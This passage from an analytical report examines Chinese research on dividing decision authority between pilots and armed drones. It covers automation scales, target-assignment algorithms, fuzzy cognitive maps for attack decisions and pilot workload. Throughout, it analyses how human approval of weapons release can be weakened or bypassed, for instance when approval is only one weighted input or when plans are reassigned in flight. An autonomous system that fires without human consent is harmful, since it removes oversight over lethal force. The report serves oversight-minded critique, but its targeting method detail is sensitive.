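The scoring stage can choose only among the levels that step 4 passes to it. If those levels include none that require human approval, a safer set of weights cannot make the method select one.

That can happen when the ratings differ only slightly. If experts rate the contribution of human strengths to a firing decision at 0 to 2, from "normal" to "comparatively large", and that of machine strengths one step higher, at 1 to 3, then p is 0.25 and the range is levels 6 to 8. At level 6 the human can still veto the decision, but at levels 7 and 8 the machine fires first and tells the human afterwards, if at all. If the machine's rating is one step higher still, at 2 to 4, p falls to 0 and only levels 9 and 10 remain, even though the experts still think human strengths contribute something useful. At level 9 the machine decides whether to inform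 the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

A drone could easily get such ratings for a shot at a launcher that is about to move, because it is fast and accurate. The only dependable way to keep the shot with a person under this method is therefore to assign it in step 2, before anyone calculates p. Liu and colleagues do not say whether weapons release belongs in that step. They may have assumed it does, since rules on the use of force are an obvious example of a policy that restricts a function. But their description also fits a system in which no rule covers firing and the decision goes to the experts along with everything else.

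To work as a safeguard, the mandatory step would also need a rule without loose exceptions. Liu and colleagues describe the step as applying simple, single rules. "A human approves every shot" is such a rule, but the 2008 wording on weapon authorisation, "manual and rarely veto", is not.

### A decision made before take-off

Liu and colleagues carry out the whole procedure during system design. The resulting allocation is static, since none of the inputs changes during a mission. The workload input is an evaluator's guess about a typical commander, and the method has no term for the current threat or the state of the data link.

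With a fixed level of automation, the commander always knows which questions to expect, testers can examine one arrangement instead of many, and jamming alone cannot give the drone new authority. But the commander gets no relief when overloaded, and the method does not provide for link loss.

Liu had already worked on task assignment, which does change in flight. According to its abstract, *Cooperative task assignment method of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle formation* (Liu and Zhang, 2010) used a bidding process to distribute jobs among aircraft before and during the mission. The bidding and the 2014 method could run together in one formation, since the bidding does not change the right to approve a strike that the designers gave the commander.

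The allocation can change between versions of the system. Liu and colleagues call the process iterative and write that its result should be adjusted as commanders become better trained and automation improves. Better automation raises the machine's ratings, which lowers p. Unless human ratings rise as well, each revision will tend to move functions up the scale. A function could move from level 4 to level 6 over some years without anyone debating whether it should run automatically unless a human vetoes it, because each round of ratings would have followed the accepted procedure. Functions assigned by the mandatory step won't shift this way as long as the rule behind them stands.

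### Later work on the same question

In 2016 Zhong Yun, Yao Peiyang and Sun Yu of the Air Force Engineering University published *Decision-making allocation method in manned/unmanned combat aerial vehicle cooperative engagement* in the same journal as the 2014 article. Zhang and colleagues list it in the bibliography of their review. Its title suggests a subject closer to combat than the Luoyang example, because it refers to armed drones in an engagement rather than command systems in general. The title and page range don't show whether the method uses the ten-level scale, lets the allocation change in flight or treats weapons release separately, so they are no evidence either way on who fires.

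It is easy to confuse with another paper from the same group and the same year. Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2016) wrote about task allocation, and their abstract describes an algorithm modelled on ant colonies that distributes jobs among armed drones under a crewed aircraft's "limited control". The algorithm takes the limit on the crew's control as given and works out which drone does each job.

A more recent paper, *Human-Machine Function Allocation Strategy for Formation Decision-Making Tasks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), addresses the problem of an officer who has too much work and decides too slowly. According to the abstract, Wang, Li and colleagues divide decision-making into the four stages of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a US Air Force model of combat decisions. They set out several levels of automation for each stage, combine them into complete schemes that keep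 the officer in the loop, and then search those schemes for the best one.

A condition on the whole chain is an advantage over the Luoyang method, which scores each function separately and doesn't link one function's level to another's. Under that method, every function in a chain could end up at level 7 or above, and the commander would then have no say at any point between detection and attack. The condition rules that out, but how much protection it gives depends on the stage at which the officer must take part. If the officer must confirm what the sensors have seen, which is part of the orient stage, the drone could still decide and act alone. The abstract does not name the stage at which Wang and colleagues require the officer's consent.

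## Assigning targets and tasks within the team

A person or a computer has to work out which aircraft goes where, regardless of who has the authority to decide. The largest strand of the Chinese literature on crewed and uncrewed teams covers algorithms that take a list of aircraft and a list of targets and produce a plan that matches them.

### An objective and its limits

In a simple version of the problem, every pairing of an aircraft with a target gets a score, and the algorithm looks for the set of pairings with the highest total. Let x(i, j) be 1 if aircraft i takes target j and 0 if it does not. The algorithm then maximises

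Σ x(i, j) · [v(j) · p(i, j) − c(i) · q(i, j)],

where v is the value of the target, p the chance of success, c the value of the aircraft and q the chance of losing it. The limits come on top. An aircraft with two missiles cannot make three strikes, it needs enough fuel to get home, and a scout may have to find a target before anyone can attack it.

Someone has to supply all these numbers, and wartime intelligence is poor. According to their abstract, Li, Wang and colleagues use intervals instead of single values for this reason in *Cooperative task assignment algorithm of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle in uncertain environment*. An interval can represent uncertainty about an estimate, but it can't correct an estimate that is wrong.

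### A small example

In an example with invented numbers, a crewed aircraft and two drones face a radar and a missile launcher, worth 10 points each, and an undefended radio relay worth 5. The crewed aircraft is worth 20 points and each drone 4. Any aircraft that attacks the radar or the launcher has a one in four chance of being lost. Drone A's missile is guided by camera and works against both. Drone B's missile homes in on radar signals, so it does badly against the launcher, which emits none. Each aircraft can attack one target.

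| | Radar: chance, score | Launcher: chance, score | Relay: chance, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.8, 7 | 0.6, 5 | 0.4, 2 |
| Drone B | 0.7, 6 | 0.3, 2 | 0.4, 2 |
| Crewed aircraft | 0.9, 4 | 0.6, 1 | 0.8, 4 |

Drone A's score against the radar, for example, is 10 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.25 = 7.

A central computer with the whole table can compare all six ways of giving each aircraft a different target. The best assignment sends drone A to the launcher, drone B to the radar and the crewed aircraft to the relay, for a total of 15. Drone A is the better drone for the radar, but it goes to the launcher because no other aircraft in the team can do much against the launcher.

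The main alternative is the contract net protocol, in which one party announces a job, the others bid, and the best bidder gets it. If the radar is announced first, drone A wins it with a bid of 7. Drone B then wins the launcher with 2 against the crewed aircraft's 1, and the crewed aircraft takes the relay. The total is 13, even though every job went to the highest bidder. If the launcher had been announced first, the same bidding would have reached 15.

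One fix is to let aircraft trade assignments afterwards. If the drones swap targets, the total rises from 13 to 15. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* includes such an exchange after two rounds of bidding. Groups of units bid for jobs in the first round, and the units inside each group bid in the second.

Another fix is to put a price on using each drone. If 2 points are subtracted for using drone A, the radar is worth 5 with drone A and 6 with drone B, so it goes to B. The launcher is still worth more with drone A, by 3 to 2. He, Gong and colleagues (2025) also use prices, which change with the state of the team's resources, in *A Flexible Combinatorial Auction Algorithm (FCAA) for Multi-Task Collaborative Scheduling of Heterogeneous UAVs*. Their abstract describes an auction of combinations of jobs, after a step that reduces the number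 of combinations. The work comes from the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment and the Beijing Institute of Technology.

### Central planning or bidding

In their review, Zhang and colleagues sort the methods into families and list what each is good and bad at.

| Family | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Central, exact (such as integer programming) | High-quality solutions for the team as a whole | Cannot accurately describe large problems in complex settings, or a battle's randomness and change |
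| Central, heuristic (such as genetic or ant colony algorithms) | Simple and easy to implement | Unstable results; ignores complicated links between constraints; scales badly |
| Distributed (contract net, auctions) | Fast, flexible and robust | Weaker solutions for the whole team; current drones lack computing power |
| Hybrid | Combines central and distributed strengths | Hard to design; needs capable systems and a reliable data link |

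People accept an unstable heuristic because the number of possible plans can be so large. Exact methods quickly solve one-to-one problems like the example, even large ones. But there are about 4 × 10²² ways to distribute 25 jobs among eight aircraft, not counting the order in which each aircraft does its jobs.

The last row of the table is a problem for a team under jamming. Bidding is attractive partly because the drones can carry on without a central planner as long as they can still reach each other, and a hybrid gives up some of that independence. *Hybrid task assignment algorithm for multi-unmanned aerial vehicles in unbalanced scenarios* (Chang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that first groups neighbouring tasks into clusters. The drones then form coalitions until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no drone gains by changing its choice alone. According to the abstract,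 the algorithm clearly outperformed those it was compared with.

An equilibrium may not be the best plan. The 13-point result in the example is an equilibrium if the drones evaluate each move by the team's total. If only drone A switched from the radar to the launcher, both drones would attack the launcher and neither would attack the radar. The total improves only if the drones swap targets, which requires both to move together.

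### From tenders in 2010 to sand cats in 2026

Liu and Zhang built their 2010 bidding method on the contract net and gave tasks different priorities. In their abstract, they report good results in a simulated combat scenario but give no figures. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2013), in *Cooperative Task Assignment of Manned /Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Formation in Air Combat*, added rules on the order of tasks and an "acquaintance model". In such a model, each aircraft generally keeps a record of what the others can do, so it can announce tasks only to likely bidders.

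Some jobs need more resources than any one drone has. Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Formation and adjustment of manned/unmanned combat aerial vehicle cooperative engagement system*, describe each job as a demand for eight kinds of resource and each drone as a supply of them. Their scenario has 20 armed drones, initially in four groups of five. The first job in their table needs 5, 2 and 6 units of the first three resources and 1 of the eighth. None of the five drones in the capability table can meet this demand alone, but the second and fourth can together. The journal's public record has only these input tables and no abstract, so it doesn't show how well the method worked. Zhang and colleagues also list a 2018 conference paper by Wang Chang, Niu Yifeng and colleagues on "dynamic task allocation" in mixed teams. Its title suggests that the tasks change, but isn't evidence that authority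 does.

The most recent study of a mixed team is *Multi-agent collaborative task pre-allocation based on improved sand cat swarm optimization algorithm* (2026), by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University. Zhou also works at AVIC's flight control institute in Xi'an. The full text is available. Their algorithm keeps 50 candidate plans and moves them towards good ones, in a search loosely modelled on how sand cats hunt. It also removes related tasks from a plan and reinserts them where they add the least distance.

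Each plan is a row of numbers, one per job. The digits before the decimal point identify the aircraft, and the digits after it give the order in which that aircraft does its jobs. Jobs numbered 2.2, 2.5 and 2.6 all go to aircraft 2, in that order.

In the main test, eight crewed and uncrewed aircraft share 25 scouting and attack tasks against ground targets. The objective weights task benefit at 0.3, threat at 0.4 and distance at 0.3, with penalties for overloading an aircraft or missing a time window. After about 110 of its 300 rounds, the search settled on a plan that gives each aircraft two to four tasks.

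It is hard to tell how good that plan is, because Zhou and colleagues compared their algorithm with three others only on a standard delivery problem, in which vehicles must reach customers within set times. Their algorithm found a route of 230.8 km, about 1 per cent shorter than the runner-up's 233.3 km, while a genetic algorithm's route was 247.8 km. Its advantage in speed was larger. It converged after 16 rounds on average, while the others took between 52 and 95.

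The combat test has no such comparison, and its final score of 421.67 is puzzling. The paper describes scaling the three parts of the objective to a common range and applying weights that add up to 1, which should produce a much smaller number. Penalties could account for the difference, but then the "best" plan would violate some of its own limits. Zhou and colleagues don't break the score down.

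### Where the pilot appears

In the model of Zhou and colleagues, a commander sets the three weights and a command centre decides how many aircraft each job needs. People have no further role in the model. A crewed aircraft has the same attributes as a drone, including a value, a limit on jobs and a chance of surviving each one. The table of results lists aircraft P1 to P8 without marking which of them carry a pilot, and the paper describes no step at which anyone accepts the plan.

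A pilot can thus be represented in the calculation solely by the value assigned to the crewed aircraft. In the invented example, the crewed aircraft stays away from the radar because it is worth 20 points. If it were worth 4, like a drone, the plan that sends the pilot against the radar would tie for first place.

A pilot's attention could also be a constraint. Suppose the pilot in the example can supervise only one drone attack. The best plan then sends drone A to the radar and the crewed aircraft to the relay, and nobody attacks the launcher. This plan scores 11 points, 4 fewer than the best plan without the limit. Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2016) may include such a constraint in *Cooperative Task Allocation Method of MCAV/UCAV Formation*, since they place their armed drones under the crewed aircraft's "limited control". Their abstract mentions "various constraints" but does not make clear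 whether the limit on control is one of them.

*Distributed cooperative target assignment method of manned combat agents and unmanned combat agents* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2014) defines the human role before introducing the mathematics. It describes unmanned aircraft as "controlled by" manned ones and starts from assumptions about the team's structure and functions. One of the four authors belonged to a military unit in Chengdu.

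Tasks can also be assigned without a pilot. Lü Ye, Zhou Rui and colleagues (2025), in *基于多轮次分布式拍卖的异构多任务分配算法* ("A multi-round distributed auction algorithm for heterogeneous tasks"), let drones divide detection, attack and damage assessment among themselves, and the abstract mentions no human. The algorithm gives nearby drones priority, with allowance for the target's value and the order of tasks. Each drone calculates and communicates on its own schedule. *Autonomous Teaming* is designed for battles in which the command structure may be disrupted, so the units must be able to divide tasks when there may be no one to consult.

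Research on how drones should manoeuvre in air combat has the same gap. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) observe in *Research on MAV-UAV cooperative air combat maneuver decision* that most of this research assumes full autonomy and that work on drones under limited supervision is rare.

Leaving the pilot out is defensible, because optimisation is enough work for one paper and engineers can add an approval screen to any of these algorithms later. But approval takes time, and that can change which plan is best. If a pilot needs 20 seconds to check each strike, a plan with five strikes in one minute is impossible, but an algorithm that leaves out the checking time will keep proposing it if it scores well.

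### Accepting a plan and permitting a shot

When an algorithm assigns a missile to a target, it reserves the missile for that target based on estimates someone has already made. The drone must still fly there before releasing the weapon, and by then a target such as a launcher may have moved, or a bus may have stopped beside it.

The mathematics does not distinguish between assigning a missile and clearing it to fire. In the scheme of Zhou and colleagues, the number 2.5 records who does a job and when, but not whether anyone has cleared it. Their method comes from delivery planning, and one sentence describes putting "customers" back on a route subject to limits on ammunition. A delivery van needs no instruction to deliver beyond its route, but a strike needs a separate instruction, which the designers have to add.

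Bidding raises the same difficulty because the winner of a tender is normally expected to do the job. If the job is to strike a radar, awarding it amounts to an order to fire unless the protocol has another step before launch. The abstract of Liu and Zhang's paper does not describe such a step.

A pilot who presses "accept" on a whole plan could therefore be authorising the drones only to set off towards their targets, or also to fire when they arrive. The screen could look the same in both cases. In the second case, the plan as a whole is at level 5 of the American scale, since nothing happens until the pilot agrees, but the individual shots are more like level 7 or above, because the drones fire without further approval.

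A pilot who has an hour before take-off to study pictures of a fixed target, such as a bridge, may make a better-informed decision by approving the whole plan then than by answering a ten-second prompt in the cockpit. Zhou and colleagues plan before the mission, when, they note, time is less tight. The case for approving a whole plan is weaker if the targets move, and weaker still if software can change the plan in flight.

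Suppose the pilot in the example accepts the 15-point plan and the enemy then shoots down drone B. The algorithm runs again and moves drone A from the launcher to the radar. The pilot had accepted an attack on the radar and the use of drone A's missile against the launcher, but not the use of that missile against the radar. If drone A's missile has the larger warhead and there are houses near the radar, the new plan could do more damage to them than the one the pilot accepted. Software that checks only whether the target and the missile both appear in the accepted plan would still allow the shot.

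The safer rule limits each approval to one weapon and one target, and cancels it when either changes. The pilot would then have to decide on a new approval after every reassignment that involves a weapon, most often during a fight, when aircraft are being lost and plans change fastest.

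## Drones that decide and a pilot who intervenes

A pilot who has to approve every new pairing of weapon and target may have little time for anything else. Some Chinese researchers instead let the drone make its own decisions by default, and the pilot intervenes only to change one.

*Human/unmanned-aerial-vehicle team collaborative decision-making with limited intervention* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) proposes a scheme of this kind, with the crewed aircraft as "leader" and the drones as "followers". The paper comes from Northwestern Polytechnical University, as did the 2008 simulation. Its abstract outlines the scheme but gives no formulas or measurements.

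The researchers start from a team in which different aircraft make decisions at different levels, each has only part of the information, and the links between them are limited. A drone close to a target may have information the leader lacks, and sending everything to the leader for a decision takes time and bandwidth. Lü and colleagues add that a crewed leader trying to slip past enemy defences has to keep silent so that radar doesn't find it early, and any order it transmits could give it away.

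Limited intervention resembles the veto level because in both, the drone goes ahead if the pilot does nothing. But a drone at the veto level first announces what it will do and waits. The abstract doesn't establish whether the followers announce their decisions or the leader has to notice that something is going wrong.

### How a fuzzy cognitive map works

The drones in this scheme decide using fuzzy cognitive maps, which are diagrams of causes and effects that a computer can run. Each node is a concept, such as "threat", with a value that is usually between 0 and 1. The map is "fuzzy" because a concept can be partly true, so a threat can be 0.8 instead of just present or absent. Each arrow from one concept to another has a weight, which is positive if the first concept increases the second and negative if it reduces it.

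American engineers had proposed such maps for drones more than a decade earlier. In *Fuzzy Cognitive Map-Based Hierarchical, Supervisory Mission Controls for UAVs*, Heiges and McMichael (2003) used nodes for actions, events and the motives for an action. A drone's autonomy comes from how these concepts interact, and the designer encodes it in the map's layout and weights.

The computer updates each concept with a rule such as

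new value of i = f(input to i + Σ w(j, i) · value of j),

where w(j, i) is the weight of the arrow from j to i, and f keeps the result within the permitted range. It repeats this until the values stop changing. (Some maps never settle and go round in a cycle instead, so a designer has to check.)

A map with three concepts, "threat", "ammunition" and "attack", can show the process with invented numbers. A drone's sensors measure the threat from a missile launcher as 0.8, and its magazine is full, so ammunition is 1. Threat and ammunition each have an arrow to "attack" with a weight of +0.5. Attacking should reduce the threat and will use up ammunition, so "attack" has an arrow back to each with a weight of −0.5. The drone attacks if the attack value settles above 0.5.

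Attack starts at 0. In each round, the computer updates threat and ammunition from the previous attack value, then updates attack from those new values.

| Round | Threat | Ammunition | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Settled | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The first round ignores an attack's likely losses and gains, so it sets the attack value too high. The second round lowers the value too far, and a program that stopped there would hold fire. Later swings are smaller, and the value settles at 0.6, so the drone attacks.

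### Where a pilot can push

A pilot can intervene at several points in this map. The simplest way is to add an input to "attack", with a negative value to discourage it. The pilot could also correct a reading, for instance after recognising that the launcher is probably a decoy, or fix the attack value at 0 regardless of the rest of the map.

| Pilot's input | Settled attack value | Drone |
|---|---|---|
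| None | 0.60 | Attacks |
| Adds −0.1 to attack | 0.53 | Attacks |
| Adds −0.3 to attack | 0.40 | Holds fire |
| Lowers the threat reading from 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.40 | Holds fire |
| Fixes attack at 0 | 0.00 | Holds fire |

In the second row, the drone attacks even though the pilot has intervened against the attack. The pilot's input of −0.3 would be enough to stop the attack if it took full effect, but it lowers the attack value by only 0.2. The map predicts that a weaker attack will leave more of the threat and more ammunition, and both push the attack value back up, offsetting a third of the pilot's input.

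This may be reasonable for a route, where the pilot might want the drone to weigh a preference against fuel and danger, but it would be a poor way to stop a missile. Only the last row gives the pilot the final decision regardless of the other numbers.

The map also counts a full magazine as a reason to attack, so the attack value settles at 0.4 even when the sensors report no threat. Ammunition should instead be a condition that a drone must meet before it can fire. A map that only adds up influences cannot express such a condition, so the designer must build it in separately.

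Human approval is the same sort of condition. If the designer adds it to the map as a fourth concept, with a weight of +0.3 on attack, the attack value settles at 0.8 when the pilot approves and 0.6 when the pilot doesn't, so the drone attacks even without approval. To make approval binding, the designer has to put it outside the sum, as a separate condition that blocks the attack until the pilot approves.

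### Three strategies for the leader

In an earlier paper, *Cooperative effect analysis of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle team*, Chen, Gao and Yu (2011) used a fuzzy cognitive map to assess how well crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together. They represented the influences on cooperation as nodes, which let them combine experts' knowledge with calculation. A badly chosen weight in that map produces a misleading assessment, but the same mistake in the 2015 scheme could change what the drone does, because there the map runs its decisions.

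The 2015 scheme combines two extensions of the basic map. An agent-based map divides the reasoning among several software agents. A dynamic map allows for change over time, which the three-concept example does only through its feedback. Chen and colleagues use both to build a layered decision model for the follower that can respond to its surroundings.

The leader then has three intervention strategies for different conditions, designed to suit different levels of decision. The abstract does not describe the strategies or the conditions for using them. They could correspond to levels such as the mission's goal, the choice of target and the manoeuvre, or they could be increasingly forceful ways of changing one decision. Both readings are equally consistent with the abstract, which does not mention weapons.

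The word "limited" is also ambiguous. Chen and colleagues write that the three strategies reflect the limited nature of the intervention process, which could mean that the pilot rarely needs to intervene or that the pilot is entitled to change only some decisions. How often the pilot intervenes is separate from how much authority the pilot has, since a pilot could intervene constantly without being able to stop a launch.

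According to the abstract, the simulation showed that the followers could adapt to changes around them and make full use of their ability to decide for themselves. It also showed that intervention at different levels reduced the leader's load and kept decisions effective and feasible. The abstract gives no figure for the reduction and doesn't name the baseline. Almost any scheme will reduce the leader's load compared with steering every drone by hand. A comparison with the veto level, where the leader can also leave most decisions alone, would be more informative.

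The English version of this result differs slightly from the Chinese. It refers to the leader's "control workload", which sounds like a measurement of a person, while the Chinese refers to the control load on the leader *platform*, meaning the aircraft. A simulation could measure the aircraft's load without a pilot, by counting the commands the aircraft sends. Fewer commands may well mean less work for a pilot, but one who sends none for ten minutes could still be watching three drones intently. The abstract mentions no human participants, so the result is best read as a claim about how much the leader has to control, with the pilot's mental workload still to be tested.

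### An armed drone's decision to attack

Two years later, members of the group applied the same type of map to attack decisions, which have more serious consequences. In *Autonomous attack decision-making of UCAV based on ABFCM model framework*, Chen, Xu and Gao (2017) apply an agent-based fuzzy cognitive map (ABFCM) to a single armed drone and its operator. They aim to use the drone's ability to decide and to relieve the operator.

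The model has three layers: information processing, decision reasoning and human-machine interaction. It divides the attack decision among agents in these layers, gives each agent its own causal model, and organises the agents' reasoning into a whole. According to the abstract, a simulation confirmed that the model is reasonable and feasible, but the abstract doesn't describe a scenario or give the number of correct or mistaken attacks.

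The drone's own model clearly produces the attack decision, since the title calls the decision autonomous and the agents together do the reasoning that leads to it. It is less clear what the decision includes. It could be the choice of target or weapon, the moment to begin an approach, the launch itself or some combination of these. The abstract does not rule out an "attack decision" that stops short of weapons release.

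The abstract does not describe human approval either. Chen and colleagues gave the operator some place in the model through the third layer, but an interaction layer can work in very different ways. In the three-concept example, it might display the attack value of 0.6 while the drone goes ahead. It might pass the operator's view to the reasoning layer as one more input, which the other inputs could outweigh. Or it might hold the decision until the operator accepts it. All three designs fit the description, but only the last requires the operator's consent.

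Chen and colleagues also write that the model would improve the drone's ability to fight autonomously "under the supervisory control mode". Supervisory control generally means that a person sets goals, watches the machine and steps in when necessary, while the machine handles the details, so they probably did not mean a drone with no human involvement. But the term could cover a supervisor who must approve each shot or one who can only call off the next. The abstract is evidence that Chinese researchers have modelled an armed drone reaching its own decision to attack, but not that they have modelled one allowed to fire without asking.

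### What prompts an intervention

In 2018, Zhong Yun, Yao Peiyang and colleagues at the Air Force Engineering University published a paper on pilot intervention from the standpoint of human factors, the study of how people's abilities and limits affect their work with machines. The group published another paper on mixed teams that year, about forming and adjusting them, which lists Zhong as a doctoral student interested in decision support. A human factors approach suggests that when the pilot should step in depends on the crew's capacity as well as the state of the battle. But the paper's subject alone doesn't establish what would trigger an intervention, or whether a firing decision would be treated differently from a change of course.

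The group then adopted the kind of map used at Northwestern. Zhong, Yao and colleagues (2021) apply a type of fuzzy cognitive map to a combat team in *Interactive cooperative decision-making of manned-unmanned aerial vehicle combat system based on HFCM*. The word "interactive" implies that the crewed aircraft and the drones influence each other, but the title doesn't identify what triggers an interaction. The drone might ask for help, the pilot might interrupt, or they might exchange proposals until they agree.

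The pilot, the drone or a separate program that monitors both could start an intervention. Leaving this to the pilot preserves the pilot's initiative, but the pilot must notice when to intervene. If the drone requests intervention, the pilot does not have to watch it constantly, but the drone must be able to identify which of its decisions are doubtful.

It is hard to specify when the drone should ask the pilot. In the three-concept example, the designer could have it ask whenever the attack value settles between 0.45 and 0.55, close to the threshold. This would usually catch the close calls. But suppose the launcher is the decoy from the earlier example. The sensors report a threat of 0.8 and the attack value settles at 0.6, so the drone doesn't ask. A pilot who knew about the decoy would have lowered the reading to 0.2 and stopped the attack, but the pilot doesn't intervene because the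 drone hasn't asked. The rule fails here because the attack value doesn't reflect what the sensors missed.

Duan and colleagues (2025) design five modes of cooperation between pilot and drones in a separate program, described in the Beihang University book *仿鸟群智能的有人/无人机共融自主控制* ("Bird-inspired autonomous control of integrated manned and unmanned aircraft"). Their system switches between the modes by fixed rules, using models of the pilot's workload and of trust in the automation. This makes the system adaptive, but the outline of the method doesn't show whether the pilot can refuse a switch.

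In the same book, Duan and colleagues describe experiments in which people intervened while flocks of homing pigeons avoided obstacles. They used the results to model how a flock turns and how it splits. The example of one drone leaves out splitting. When a pilot diverts one member of a group, the others may follow it or carry on without it.

### Can a busy pilot step in on time?

The case for fewer interventions is stronger than a general wish to save effort, because delays grow faster than the number of questions. A simple queue shows why. Assume that each drone produces one decision a minute at random moments, and that the pilot needs 15 seconds on average to deal with one, sometimes much less and sometimes much more. The pilot takes the decisions in order and does nothing else. Standard queueing formulas then give these results:

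| Decisions referred per minute | Pilot's time occupied | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20 seconds | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 30 seconds | 37% |
| 3 | 75% | 60 seconds | 61% |
| 4 | 100% | Grows without limit | Nearly all, in the end |

If three drones refer every decision to the pilot, the pilot is in theory still free a quarter of the time, but most answers take more than half a minute. If the drones make two out of three decisions themselves, the average wait falls from a minute to 20 seconds, and the pilot can give the remaining third proper attention. Chen and colleagues don't make this calculation in their abstract, but it is probably the best argument for their approach.

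Team design can also take this delay into account, since a structure that seems efficient when responses are immediate may seem less so when each one takes 20 seconds. *Design method of organizational structure for MAVs and UAVs heterogeneous team* (2018), also from Northwestern Polytechnical University, considers interaction latency in organising a team whose autonomy can change, along with other factors such as the team's physical and "intelligent" resources and the vulnerability of its network.

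The objection concerns answers that arrive too late. Three drones in the queue produce 180 decisions an hour. If they refer every decision to the pilot and wait for permission, about 109 answers take longer than 30 seconds. The drones may lose many opportunities, but they do nothing without the pilot's agreement. If they refer only 60 decisions and go ahead when the pilot hasn't answered within 30 seconds, they carry out about 13 of those without an answer. They never refer the other 120, so they carry out about 133 of the 180 decisions without an answer from a human.

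This is probably a good trade-off for route changes and sensor settings, since most of the 133 would have been routine and easy to reverse. It would be hard to defend for missile launches, even if the drones were usually right.

The queueing model also overstates the pilot's availability, because the pilot has an aircraft to fly. Difficult decisions rarely arrive at random, either. A missile battery that switches on may threaten all the drones and the crewed aircraft together, so the drones need help just when the pilot is trying to survive. In the American experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, operators destroyed cancelled targets more often in the busier sessions, even though they were sitting at workstations and not under fire.

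As another reason for caution, Duan and colleagues write in their preface that swarms still cannot match human intelligence in cognition, reasoning and decision-making. They expect that drones will for some time be unable to provide the situational awareness and real-time decisions that fast-changing, contested missions require, and they therefore argue for putting people and drones in the same team. These limits also mean that a drone is likely to need correction most when events are fast and confusing, and the pilot has the least time to understand what it is doing.

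To intervene, the pilot has to notice the problem, work out what the drone intends, choose a response and send it, and the drone has to receive it in time. Limited intervention leaves fewer decisions waiting for the pilot's attention, but the pilot may take longer to work out what the drone intends. After leaving a drone alone for ten minutes, the pilot may have to start from nothing, without the understanding that comes from having approved its last ten decisions. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to put pilots in a simulator, let the drones make occasional mistakes, and record how many the pilots caught before the action became irreversible.

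A designer can set different defaults for different drone functions. The fuzzy cognitive map could choose the route, control the sensors and even rank targets, with the pilot intervening as needed, while a separate gate blocks the launch command until the pilot approves it. The queue would then contain only launches and the few other decisions that the pilot chose to examine. This keeps most of the saving that Chen and colleagues seek, but a drone may miss a fleeting target while it waits for a pilot who is busy or whose radio is silent.

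## Measuring the pilot's workload

A system that gives drones more authority when the pilot is overloaded must detect the overload during the flight. Engineers therefore look for signs that a computer can read, such as brain waves, heartbeat or the pilot's recent performance. The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA-TLX, on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they did. A pilot can't fill it in under missile attack, and answers given after landing come too late for the system to use.

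A classifier, a program trained on recordings from people under known levels of load, turns each stretch of these signals into a label or a score, say from 0 to 1. A threshold then determines what counts as overload, for example any score above 0.7. Finally, a rule changes the division of authority, perhaps by letting the drones change route unless the pilot vetoes it, instead of requiring the pilot's permission first. If this reduces the pilot's workload, the signals change too, and the system becomes a closed loop.

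### A simulated pilot at five levels

Low workload can be a bad sign, because a pilot with little to do may lose situation awareness, the ability to notice what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next. In *An Assessment Method of Pilot Situation Awareness in Manned/Unmanned-Aerial-Vehicles Team* (2018), Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University calculate this awareness at five levels of automation. The study is a simulation without human participants, and the researchers chose the inputs. The full text is public.

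In the model, a pilot divides attention among four kinds of information: the fighter's parameters, the battlefield, the decisions reached and the results of tasks. Each kind receives a share

f = A / (sum of A over all four kinds), with A = B · p · μ · S / E.

Here B is how often the information occurs, p the probability that the pilot judges its importance correctly, μ its importance, S how much it stands out on the display, and E the effort of looking at it.

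| Level | Fighter | Battlefield | Decisions | Results | Awareness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Command control | 18.5% | 74.0% | 7.5% | 0 | 0.375 |
| Consent management | 3.2% | 41.6% | 55.2% | 0 | 0.473 |
| Exception management | 0 | 4.7% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 0.395 |
| Completely independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Judging by their names, consent management corresponds to permission and exception management to veto. Chen and colleagues conclude that a pilot who needs high awareness can switch to either.

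To get from attention to awareness, the model adds the chance that the pilot understands what they notice and the chance that they can then predict what follows. It gives credit for each stage. Chen and colleagues don't state the credits, but 0 for missing something, 0.2 for noticing it, 0.5 for understanding it and 1 for predicting its course reproduce nine of their eleven non-zero results. (The other two look like slips. Correcting them gives 0.361 for command control and 0.415 for exception management, which leaves the order unchanged.)

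Under manual control, the researchers assume a 30 per cent chance of understanding and a 20 per cent chance of then predicting, so each unit of attention is worth 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.32. Under consent management, they assume both chances are 50 per cent for the battlefield and the decisions, so a unit of attention is worth 0.475.

The shares of attention always add up to 100 per cent, so the score is an average of these values. If the two chances were the same everywhere, the first four levels would all get the same score, however the pilot divided their attention. Consent management gets the highest score because the researchers assumed that pilots understand and predict more under it. The simulation cannot confirm that assumption, though it may be right, since a pilot who has to approve a decision has a reason to study it.

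The input values of p for command control add up to 1.19 instead of 1, because one of them is 0.53 where the paper's formula gives 0.25. With the correct value, decisions would take about 3 per cent of the pilot's attention instead of 7.5. The paper gets zero for completely independent drones because it sets every input to zero, although a real pilot would still look out of the cockpit.

The model could help a designer choose a level, but it has no live signal and no threshold. It also leaves out workload, so the level that gives the best awareness could still ask a busy pilot too many questions. Such a model can be tested against people. Chen, Guo and colleagues report in *Assessment of commanders' situation awareness* that their model predicted naval commanders' awareness better than an earlier one did.

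### Seventeen people and six electrodes

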